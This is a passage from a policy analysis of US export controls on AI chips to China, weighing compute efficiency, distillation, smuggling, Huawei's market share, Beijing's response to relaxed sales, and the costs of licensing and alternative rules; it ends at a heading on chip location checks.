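Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support this argument. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations, by a more speculative estimate, and scored 150. xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as many as Kimi and scored 147. A large advantage in training compute therefore does not guarantee a large advantage in results.

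But these comparisons overstate the Chinese models' efficiency. Kimi came out after both American models, when developers knew more about how to train cheaply. DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Low prices are also an unreliable guide to efficiency. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers were making heavy losses, with support from state funds and subsidised compute. CAISI found that V4 Pro had only a modest price advantage over GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

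DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a very good team could do with a powerful chip that the first controls did not cover.

#### Efficiency helps whoever has more chips

Supporters of the controls reply that American developers can use efficient methods too. Suppose an American developer has 100,000 chips, a Chinese developer has 10,000, and training a good model takes 10,000 chips for three months. Then someone invents a method that needs only a quarter as many chips.

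| Who uses the new method | Models the Chinese developer can train in three months | Models the American developer can train in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | 40 |
| Only the Chinese developer | 4 | 10 |

If an American and a Chinese developer both use a more efficient training method, the American developer keeps its tenfold advantage in computing power, which it can use for bigger models, more experiments or more customers. The Chinese developer catches up only while it alone has the method, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods. American companies can evidently train models with relatively little computing power too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as DeepSeek's R1, which took 4.0 × 10^24.

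This reply works if the aim is to stay ahead, but much less well if the aim is to keep China from reaching a particular level of capability. In the example, a model that used to need 40,000 chips now needs 10,000, so the Chinese developer can train it for the first time. If that model can break into a power company's network, it is dangerous even though the American developer has a better one.

Faster progress can also shorten the lag without reducing the American advantage in compute. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American developer's compute, and better chips and methods make both developers' compute ten times as effective every year. The Chinese developer would reach today's American level in 12 months. If compute became a hundred times as effective every year instead, it would take six months. A shorter lag therefore doesn't prove that the controls have stopped working.

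#### What later models add

Chinese developers have behaved as if chips matter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and was by far the largest model with published weights when it came out. Moonshot would have had little reason to build a model so expensive to train and run if clever methods were enough.

Later models have often depended on Nvidia chips as well. Moonshot reported that it trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on H800s. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which US rules barred it from buying. DeepSeek released V4 two months later. If the official was right and meant V4, the model's success is better evidence of smuggling than of an ability to do without advanced chips.

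Some evidence points the other way. In May 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. It reported performance comparable to R1, which DeepSeek had released four months earlier. Large-scale training on Chinese chips is therefore possible, but Huawei knows its own hardware better than any customer does, and DeepSeek's attempt to train on Chinese chips at around the same time failed.

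### Why the cause is hard to establish

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The years before 2022 are a poor baseline because the controls and the boom in language models began at almost the same time. Several other factors have since affected the gap between American and Chinese AI, some widening it and others narrowing it.

**Capital** is the most obvious rival explanation. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web. These figures leave out Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. That is less than $8 billion a year, which closes little of the gap. What large companies such as Alibaba spend from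 their own revenue is probably a bigger omission. Capital is also not fully separate from the controls, because a company that cannot buy chips has less to spend money on, as Tencent found in 2025.

A shortage of talent explains less of the gap. China publishes more AI research than any other country, and The Next Web reports that the flow of AI researchers to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Differences in aims may matter more than talent. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. So some of the gap may reflect a choice to use compute for other things.

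**Learning from American models** can offset the effect of the controls. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which can take far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and says K3's weak hacking results are consistent with the accusation. A distilled model might be weak at hacking because American companies block many requests for help with it, leaving less to copy. K3.1 Pro's much better hacking results in December make this evidence less convincing.

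Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helps. The analyst scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, but suggested several possible reasons, including that followers can see which approaches work and that developers can train specifically for well-known tests. If distillation helps a lot, the controls may be slowing Chinese research considerably while copied abilities hide the effect. Chinese developers would then find it much harder to overtake the models they copy than to keep up with them.

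Smuggled and rented chips also hide the effect of export controls, because they reduce the shortage the controls were meant to cause. If these chips explain why Chinese models have kept up, the controls could still have a large effect once BIS enforces them.

A ban on chip exports takes years to have its full effect, because chips bought in 2023 can still train models in 2026. The hardware gap widens as American companies install newer generations and Chinese companies keep using old H800s. According to scaling01, several American companies were working on models of around 10 trillion weights by July 2026, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. Results from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the controls' effect by 2027.

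The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat. The developers say so, ration compute, and go to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips. But this evidence does not show how many of the four to eight months come from the controls, and it does not suggest that the controls have stopped China from building models near the frontier.

### What would prove each side wrong?

Supporters of the controls would have to abandon the claim that chips hold China back if Chinese models repeatedly matched the best American ones at release, on tests their developers had not seen, while China's share of compute stayed near a tenth. One such model would not be enough, because distillation or smuggled chips might explain its success. Moonshot's fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index is the closest case so far, but the index's tests are well known, and AISI still found a lag of about four months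 in hacking.

The view that efficiency has made chips irrelevant would be wrong if the gap between American and Chinese models widened as American companies trained on larger clusters, even though both sides knew the same methods. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing the controls and a crackdown on distillation. Researchers would need to separate those two causes before counting a wider gap as evidence against the efficiency argument, for example by comparing Chinese developers that had relied heavily on distillation with those that had not.

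In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's overall score on Epoch AI's index around 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch. K3.1 Pro's hacking results suggest that Moonshot could catch up sooner, at least in hacking. A much later date would support the view that a shortage of compute is holding Chinese developers back.

Comparing Chinese companies with each other could be more informative than comparing them with American ones, because Chinese companies share much the same talent, methods and government. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in 2026, while many smaller rivals did not. If chips are the main constraint, companies that got more of them should release better models, run more experiments and serve more customers than similar companies that got few. The effect of losing compute can be tested after 17 February 2027,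 when the remote-access rule will require overseas data centres to have licences to keep supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. If companies that lose that compute and cannot replace it keep improving just as quickly, that will be strong evidence against the claim that the controls slow Chinese AI.

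## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

A shortage of American chips in China is an opportunity for Huawei. Opponents of the controls argue that the policy is therefore self-defeating, because it helps build a Chinese industry that will replace the American one.

Nvidia is the most frequent proponent of the view that the controls speed up China's chip industry. Jensen Huang says that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on US technology, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). He has also complained that the controls force Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington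 think tank, agrees and calls the policy largely a failure from the first day. Thomas Howell and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) accept that the controls hurt China in the short run, but argue in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the main effect has been to speed up the switch to Chinese products. David Sacks made a similar argument when he warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips. Part of the Brookings case for H200 sales also assumed that Chinese companies could catch up with the help of domestic chips.

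The argument has four steps:

1. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips buy Chinese ones.
2. The extra sales pay for better Chinese chips, and more of them.
3. Developers adapt their software to those chips, so Nvidia loses the hold that CUDA gives it.
4. This would not happen, or would happen much more slowly, if the United States allowed sales.

The first three could all be true without the controls being to blame, because Beijing might have pushed Nvidia out anyway.

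### What China was doing before 2022

Beijing set out to replace foreign chips years before the first AI chip controls. ITIF lists three national investment funds for the industry: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. Only the last came after October 2022. If it had grown by the same proportion as the second fund, its size would have been:

204 × (204 ÷ 139) ≈ 299 billion yuan

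The actual fund was about 15% larger. Two funds are too few to establish a reliable trend, and China created the second in the year that Washington cut Huawei off from American technology, so that fund may have been partly a response to US controls. Still, funding was clearly growing before 2022.

Estimates of total public spending vary widely. CSIS puts it at $150 billion since the programme began in 2014. Chris Miller of Tufts University, whom ITIF quotes, counts all levels of government and thinks China has probably spent as much as the American CHIPS Act "virtually every year since 2014". That law authorised $52.7 billion, so his estimate implies a total of more than $500 billion.

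This money paid for factories but did much less to win customers. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30%. According to CSIS, officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were generally better. The same was true of chipmaking equipment, where Chinese companies had only about 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025.

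This change in buyers' behaviour is the best evidence for step 1. A company that might lose its foreign supplier has its own reason to test a Chinese supplier's products, report faults and order again. Government pressure alone had not led companies to do this. But that pressure also grew. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Some of the new customers were therefore following instructions, and CSIS concedes that comprehensive data on the switch do not exist.

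### How much of the market has Nvidia lost?

Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen a long way, though nobody agrees on how far.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Before the controls | about 95% | not given |
| Hutong Research | 2025 | 55% | not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein forecast | All of 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |

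Huang's figure and both of Bernstein's appear in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, quote the Hutong estimate. The market research firm IDC's count, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), is the most detailed. It also makes Bernstein's forecast look badly wrong. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in six months, and for that to be 8% of the year's total, the market would have to be:

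678,000 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 8.5 million chips

IDC's figures imply only about 2 million chips in the first half. Bernstein may have measured sales in money instead of chips, but even then Nvidia has kept more of the market than the forecast suggested.

IDC's count also shows that Huawei made up roughly half of the fall in Nvidia's shipments. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the market and Cambricon had 5%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

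Counting chips can mislead, however. 凤凰网 notes that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34%. Few can have been H200s, which had barely begun to arrive by July. If they were all H20s, each would have about 0.15 times the processing speed of an H100, while Huawei's newest chips have about 0.5 times:

Nvidia: 678,000 × 0.15 ≈ 102,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei: 572,000 × 0.5 = 286,000 H100-equivalents

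In that case Huawei was already supplying nearly three times as much processing speed as Nvidia. If the total included many Blackwell chips, Nvidia would be far ahead.

Either way, steps 1 and 4 should be considered separately. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled while Washington was mostly loosening its rules on chip sales, so the policy of selling more did not stop Huawei from growing.

### More customers do not mean more chips

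Limits on Chinese production constrain Step 2. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have raised prices by as much as 50%, partly because memory from foreign suppliers has become expensive.

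A chipmaker that has sold out does not lose a customer when Nvidia sells another H200. The sale may push down Huawei's prices and make investors less confident about building the next factory, but these effects are slower and smaller than if every American chip sold replaced a Chinese one, which is the argument's premise. The argument will become stronger if Chinese factories expand enough to have spare capacity.

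In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company also admitted that supply could not keep up. The new chip is due in early 2027 with memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the bandwidth of the H200 and 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950. But the chip needs a lot of fast memory, which is what Huawei finds hardest to get.

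China's chip industry has also relied more on foreign factories than the word "self-sufficiency" implies. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Howell and his colleagues describe how Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend chips. Each Ascend 910C contains two such pieces, so 2 million would be enough for up to a million 910Cs, more than the total of about 800,000 Ascends of all kinds that Huawei made in 2025.

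#### Controls on chips and controls on equipment

Controls on finished chips encourage Chinese production by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers, but controls on the machines that make advanced chips hold it back by denying those chipmakers the equipment they need to supply them.

| | Equipment sold freely | Equipment controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips sold freely** | China can import chips and also expand its own output | China can import chips, but its own output stays limited |
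| **Chips controlled** | Chinese chipmakers gain customers and can expand quickly | Chinese chipmakers gain customers but struggle to supply them |

The self-defeat argument fits the bottom left of the table best. US policy since 2022 has been closer to the bottom right, with gaps. ITIF would prefer the top right. It supports tight limits on equipment, especially the most advanced lithography machines, and writes, "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." The CSIS paper points out that equipment controls are easier to enforce because chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and need experts to install and maintain them, while chips are small, easy to hide and made by the million.

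ITIF's preferred policy would limit Chinese factories without giving them a protected market. But China would get the imported chips immediately, which anyone who wants to deny China computing power would see as the main harm.

Equipment controls can encourage substitutes too. Chinese companies now supply 40% of their home market for machines that etch silicon and deposit thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip. CSIS thinks these gains probably come mostly from factories making older kinds of chip. It also cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, partly from old ASML parts. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines of this type. A working prototype would be a major achievement, but a factory needs machines that run reliably for years. CSIS says equipment controls have so far effectively kept China from moving beyond 7-nanometre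 chips, which TSMC was mass-producing by 2018.

#### How much faster would production have to grow?

The controls could speed up Chinese chip production and still leave China with much less compute. If Chinese companies could buy freely and bought a tenth of Nvidia's output, they would get about twice as much compute as all Chinese factories will produce in 2026. So even if the controls had caused all of that Chinese production, China would still have less compute this year than it would without them.

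The gap may widen before it narrows. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2028, a tenth of Nvidia's output would be about ten times what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

These calculations assume that Beijing would let companies buy a tenth of Nvidia's output, which is far from certain. They also stop at 2028. The argument that the controls are self-defeating is much more plausible over 10 or 15 years, when a Chinese industry with its own chipmaking machines and memory could supply other countries as well as China. Whether that would outweigh several years of reduced compute depends largely on how important those years are for AI.

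### How strong is the hold of Nvidia's software?

Step 3 concerns software, which chip shipments do not measure. Developers usually write an AI model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which relies on small programs called kernels to run each calculation on a particular chip. Nvidia and its customers have spent nearly two decades writing and correcting kernels for CUDA. A developer who moves to Huawei's chips may have to rewrite some of these kernels, find out why results differ slightly, and retrain staff.

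Switching away from Nvidia's chips takes the most work for the first companies, because later ones can use the fixes they share. Pushing many Chinese developers to switch at the same time could therefore permanently reduce reliance on CUDA, even if the United States later allowed sales again. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

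How far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's depends on the task. Inference is easier to move to a new chip because the model no longer changes, so engineers only have to adapt it once. Training is harder to move because researchers keep changing the code and thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, so an obscure fault can ruin an expensive run. Chinese suppliers had passed 50% of the market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips fits this pattern, although Huawei itself has trained a large model on them.

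Orders from three of China's largest AI developers also show that they have not given up on Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export under US rules, at list prices of over $35 billion in total. That dollar figure comes from Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and is more than twice the value of the H20 orders from early 2025. The orders are consistent with software keeping these companies on Nvidia, but they do not prove it, because the companies may be buying whatever they can get while Huawei is sold out.

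Smuggled and rented chips also help keep Chinese developers on CUDA, because a developer who rents an H100 in Malaysia writes the same code as one who owns it. Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. If the November 2026 rule cuts off much of that, more developers will have to learn to use Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress had expected this overseas compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to Kok and colleagues. Chinese factories make less than that 1.8 million increase in a year, so many of these developers would have to do without the extra compute.

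It is also unclear what the United States gains from China's dependence on American chips. Nvidia gains revenue, but the main benefit for national security would be leverage, the ability to threaten to cut China off. Using that threat encourages Chinese customers to find other suppliers, and the United States would have no leverage if it promised never to use it. Chinese companies have seen Washington block the H20, allow it, allow the H200 and then restrict rented compute in under two years. They would be unwise to depend on American chips again just because a licence was available.

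### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

The relaxations of the controls in 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of step 4. If the controls were the main reason China was moving away from Nvidia, relaxing them should have brought sales back.

In July 2025, Washington decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its H20 sales that autumn were negligible.

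Beijing treated the H200 similarly at first. After President Trump agreed to allow sales in December 2025, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid US chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS, and reportedly planned a cap on imports. In July 2026 it softened its position, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

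As a result, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people told Reuters. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, or the sources' figure may be too high. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and has left them out of its sales forecast.

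Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That works out to $111,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Buyers would not pay so much if Huawei's chips were a good substitute and available in sufficient numbers.

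Beijing restricted the sales and steered companies towards domestic chips, even though China's AI developers were short of compute. This badly weakens the claim that American sales would keep China dependent on American chips, because the Chinese government decides how dependent its companies may become. It let in H200s for the task where Chinese chips were weakest and protected Huawei's market in the task where Chinese chips were good enough. If this pattern holds, imported chips help China through a shortage without taking many customers from Huawei.

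But the test only shows what happened when the United States offered chips after years of controls. Beijing might have been more relaxed if Washington had never imposed controls. ABC News reports that China had already switched to promoting domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200. China's earlier funds and targets suggest that it would have wanted its own AI chips anyway, but its companies had often ignored the government's wishes while better foreign products were available.

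The test also involved older or weakened chips. Nobody knows whether Beijing would reject large numbers of Blackwell or Rubin chips, which Huawei cannot come close to matching. If Beijing let them in, developers might well stay with CUDA for longer, but China would also gain far more compute.

### Does the Cold War offer a guide?

The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from around 1950, coordinating their lists through a committee known as CoCom. Howell and his colleagues describe the effort as largely successful in CSIS's essay on the limits of the controls, but argue that the analogy with China "simply does not hold". They give several reasons:

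- Many of the technologies in question were large and changed slowly, such as aircraft engines, while chips are small and change quickly.
- US exports to the Soviet Union were mostly grain, which made it easier to spot forbidden goods. American and Chinese supply chains are deeply intertwined.
- China is far better at developing new technology than it was in the past, and now leads in some fields.

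Chips are easier to smuggle than most Cold War goods because they are smaller. Lithography machines are much closer in size to those goods, which is another reason to expect equipment controls to work better than chip controls. The speed of change could also favour the controls. A smuggled aircraft engine might have been useful to Soviet engineers for decades, whereas an H100 is already two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, so China has to keep finding new supplies.

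The Soviet Union also responded to restrictions by making its own computers, largely by copying IBM's designs, but it never caught up. Denying a country technology therefore does not always create a strong rival. The Soviet case is a weak guide to China, however, because Soviet computer makers worked in a planned economy with little competition. Huawei has to satisfy companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have used Nvidia's chips for years and can tell Huawei where its chips fall short.

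## What does licensing cost, and could other rules protect as well for less?

A company that needs an export licence has to prepare an application, check its customers, wait for an answer and plan around rules that may change. If BIS refuses, the company also loses the sale. SIA's complaint about needless burden applies to the paperwork and waiting, which harmless sales involve as well as dangerous ones. But controls are meant to stop sales, so losing one is a needless burden only if the sale would have done no harm.

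### What one application costs

In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS estimated that an application takes 29.7 minutes to submit. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work for the whole industry. At 29.7 minutes each, 100 applications would actually take 49.5 hours, which doesn't match BIS's total, but both totals are very small for a whole industry.

Filling in the form costs little because it is the easy part of applying for a license. The seller must first collect data on American supply, the buyer's customers and the security of the site, and then certify that the data is correct. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, warns that just gathering what an application needs has a cost.

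By May 2026, BIS had approved 21 licences for about 880,000 chips, or roughly 42,000 chips each. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, the average licence covered about $1.13 billion of chips. We assume that preparing an application takes 500 hours of staff and lawyers' time at $600 an hour, that money tied up in stock costs 10% a year, and that the seller's gross margin is 60%.

| Cost to the seller | Calculation | Amount |
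|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 500 × $600 | $0.3 million |
| Waiting 62 days with the chips in stock | $1.13 billion × 10% × 62 ÷ 365 | $19 million |
| Waiting 180 days with the chips in stock | $1.13 billion × 10% × 180 ÷ 365 | $56 million |
| Refusal before the chips are made | $1.13 billion × 60% | $680 million |
| Refusal after the chips are made, with no other buyer | the whole sale | $1.13 billion |

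The assumptions are rough, but the amounts are so far apart that better assumptions would not change their ranking. On a large sale, paperwork costs little, waiting costs more, and refusal costs far more than either. Paperwork can matter much more on a small sale. Sixteen H200s cost about $432,000, and a $300,000 application would wipe out the profit.

Mistakes can be expensive too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A seller that must certify facts about its customers' customers will probably spend a good deal to avoid being wrong.

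### How long do companies wait?

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, though it handled about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. It calls this pace expeditious because the law allows 90 days, and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews late in 2025.

Chip exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed compliance managers at American technology companies between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive answers, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Of those who gave an average waiting time, 56% put it above 180 days and only 22% said it was within the legal limit.

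SIA and two other trade associations distributed the survey, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply, so the results probably overstate the usual wait. BIS's average may understate the wait because it covers only finished applications. If officials decide 90 applications in 40 days each and leave 10 difficult ones undecided for a year, the average is still 40 days.

A third figure falls between the two but is much closer to BIS's. According to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), SIA's members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A long review is hard to justify for these countries because BIS is much less worried about buyers there.

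More hiring could fix delays caused by a staff shortage, but it would do little for applications waiting for a political decision. In a July letter to BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. But several companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the last stage until its leaders settled the policy. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, of which there were only seven.

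More than half of the companies (54%) said they had lost business because of licensing delays, and 76% of those willing to give a figure had more than $10 million of exports on hold. Some hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to find out where an application stood, which a small company can rarely afford. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) also reports that foreign companies are filling orders that American companies cannot ship in time. Only 30% of the companies it surveyed thought that BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines.

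These surveys are a better guide to licensing in general than to AI chips. In the CSIS survey, 88% of companies said that foreign rivals made comparable products. The H200 has much less comparable foreign competition, because Huawei's chips are slower and sold out. A Chinese company that cannot get a licensed H200 is more likely to wait, smuggle chips or rent them than to switch suppliers immediately.

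### The H20 charge

Sudden rule changes also cost companies money. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and five days later it said that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about 10% of its revenue for the quarter, and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s. AMD, whose MI308 came under the same requirement, estimated its charge at about $800 million.

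Adding Nvidia's charge to its lost sales would count part of the loss twice, since the charge is largely the cost of chips and parts that would have generated those sales. The company's revenue for the quarter was still $44.1 billion, up 69% from a year earlier.

BIS had not refused an application when Nvidia took the charge. But an indefinite licence requirement, with no sign that BIS would grant licences, had much the same effect as a refusal. Part of the loss came from the lack of warning. Chipmakers commit to parts and factory time months ahead, so Nvidia could have ordered less if it had been given notice.

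If the H20 was dangerous enough to control, though, a long warning would have defeated much of the purpose. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in roughly the ten weeks before the license requirement. At that rate, three months' notice would have allowed nearly $6 billion more in sales, and Chinese buyers would probably have rushed to order, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in late 2024.

The limited American demand that SIA points to also makes being refused an export license more expensive for the seller, whatever it means for security. When Nvidia could not sell the H20 to China, it had no other buyer for it. A company refused permission to export a popular chip loses far less, because it can sell the chip at home or use the factory capacity for something newer.

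#### Does it reduce research?

Chipmakers argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Nvidia is growing by 69% a year, so it is unlikely to cut research for lack of money. But losing the Chinese market could seriously hurt a smaller chipmaker that makes a large share of its sales there.

Congress requires BIS to report every year on how controls affect American technological leadership. For fiscal 2025, BIS wrote that the effect was positive and cited its role in AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It gave no estimate of lost revenue or research, so it is hard to tell whether economic effects received the "full consideration" the law requires.

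Some of the loss would be hard to measure because counts of refused licences leave out sales that companies never attempt. In the CSIS survey, 20% of companies were reorganising their business to avoid products in certain control categories, and several had stopped pursuing some opportunities.

### Would another rule do the job for less?

BIS approved 85% of the licence applications it processed in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics. Those applicants bore the expense of applying and were then allowed to sell. Some of that expense improved security, because officials reviewed the buyers and could attach conditions. The expense was wasted where a simpler rule would have achieved the same result.

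| Rule | Security it keeps | Burden it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Stops legal sales of the strongest chips | Applications and waiting, though every sale is lost |
| Exemption for small orders | Limits large clusters but not small military users | Paperwork where it weighs most |
| Exemption for trusted buyers | As good as the vetting and later inspections | Repeat applications |
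| Volume cap | Limits total compute, whoever receives it | Lost sales, up to the cap |
| Charge on sales | Little, unless the price puts buyers off | Lost sales, minus the charge |
| Location checks | Detect chips that have moved | Licences for countries where the main worry is resale |

A ban is cheap to run, and some licence requirements are already close to a ban. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for unusual cases such as winding down operations. Where refusal is almost certain, a published ban would save applicants their legal bills. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would cost Nvidia little, since BIS has not been licensing those sales, although it would remove any hope of making them later. The drawback of a ban is that engineers can design a chip to fall just below a fixed limit, as Nvidia did with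 the H20.

Exempting small orders from licensing would help the companies that paperwork burdens most. In China, it would also help the buyers that are hardest to catch, such as the military laboratory that wanted 16 H100s. An exemption would be safer in other countries, provided that BIS adds together the orders of all companies with the same ultimate owner. Otherwise, a smuggler who wants 5,000 chips could set up 100 companies that order 50 each.

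BIS's existing scheme for data centres vets operators in advance. An approved operator can then receive chips without a new licence each time, but must keep an inventory and report twice a year. This suits a large cloud company that buys every few months. Because vetting covers only an operator's past conduct, the scheme also needs inspections.

The January 2026 rule already caps exports of each chip model at half of its American sales. A single yearly cap on the total processing performance (TPP) of all chips sold to China would do more to deny China computing power, because BIS could set it to account for China's own production. But BIS would have to divide the allowance among Nvidia, AMD and their customers, and lobbying over shares could easily replace lobbying over licences. Either kind of cap would still require checks on buyers, because it doesn't limit what a small buyer can do with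 its chips.

#### The 25% share

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US government would take a 25% share of H200 sales. The plan faced legal obstacles because the Export Control Reform Act bans licence fees and the Constitution bans export taxes. The administration instead imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they enter the country for testing. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggests that this may be a way round the ban on fees.

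The tariff's legality is uncertain. A court could ask whether it is really the price of a licence, particularly since the President had announced it as a share of export sales. The companies best placed to sue also need BIS's approval, so the question may never reach a judge.

The tariff does very little for security. It adds $6,750 to the price of a $27,000 chip, but in October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking the equivalent of $111,000 per H200, including the rest of the server. Buyers willing to pay that much will not be deterred by the tariff. Paying it also doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

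The tariff could pay for better enforcement. If it applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion in China sales that Nvidia reported in November, it would raise about $600 million, three times BIS's annual budget. But tariff revenue goes to the Treasury's general fund, so Congress would have to appropriate the money to BIS. Meanwhile, the government makes money from each sale it approves, which creates an incentive to approve sales even though BIS's job includes refusing some.

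### How can anyone check where a chip is?

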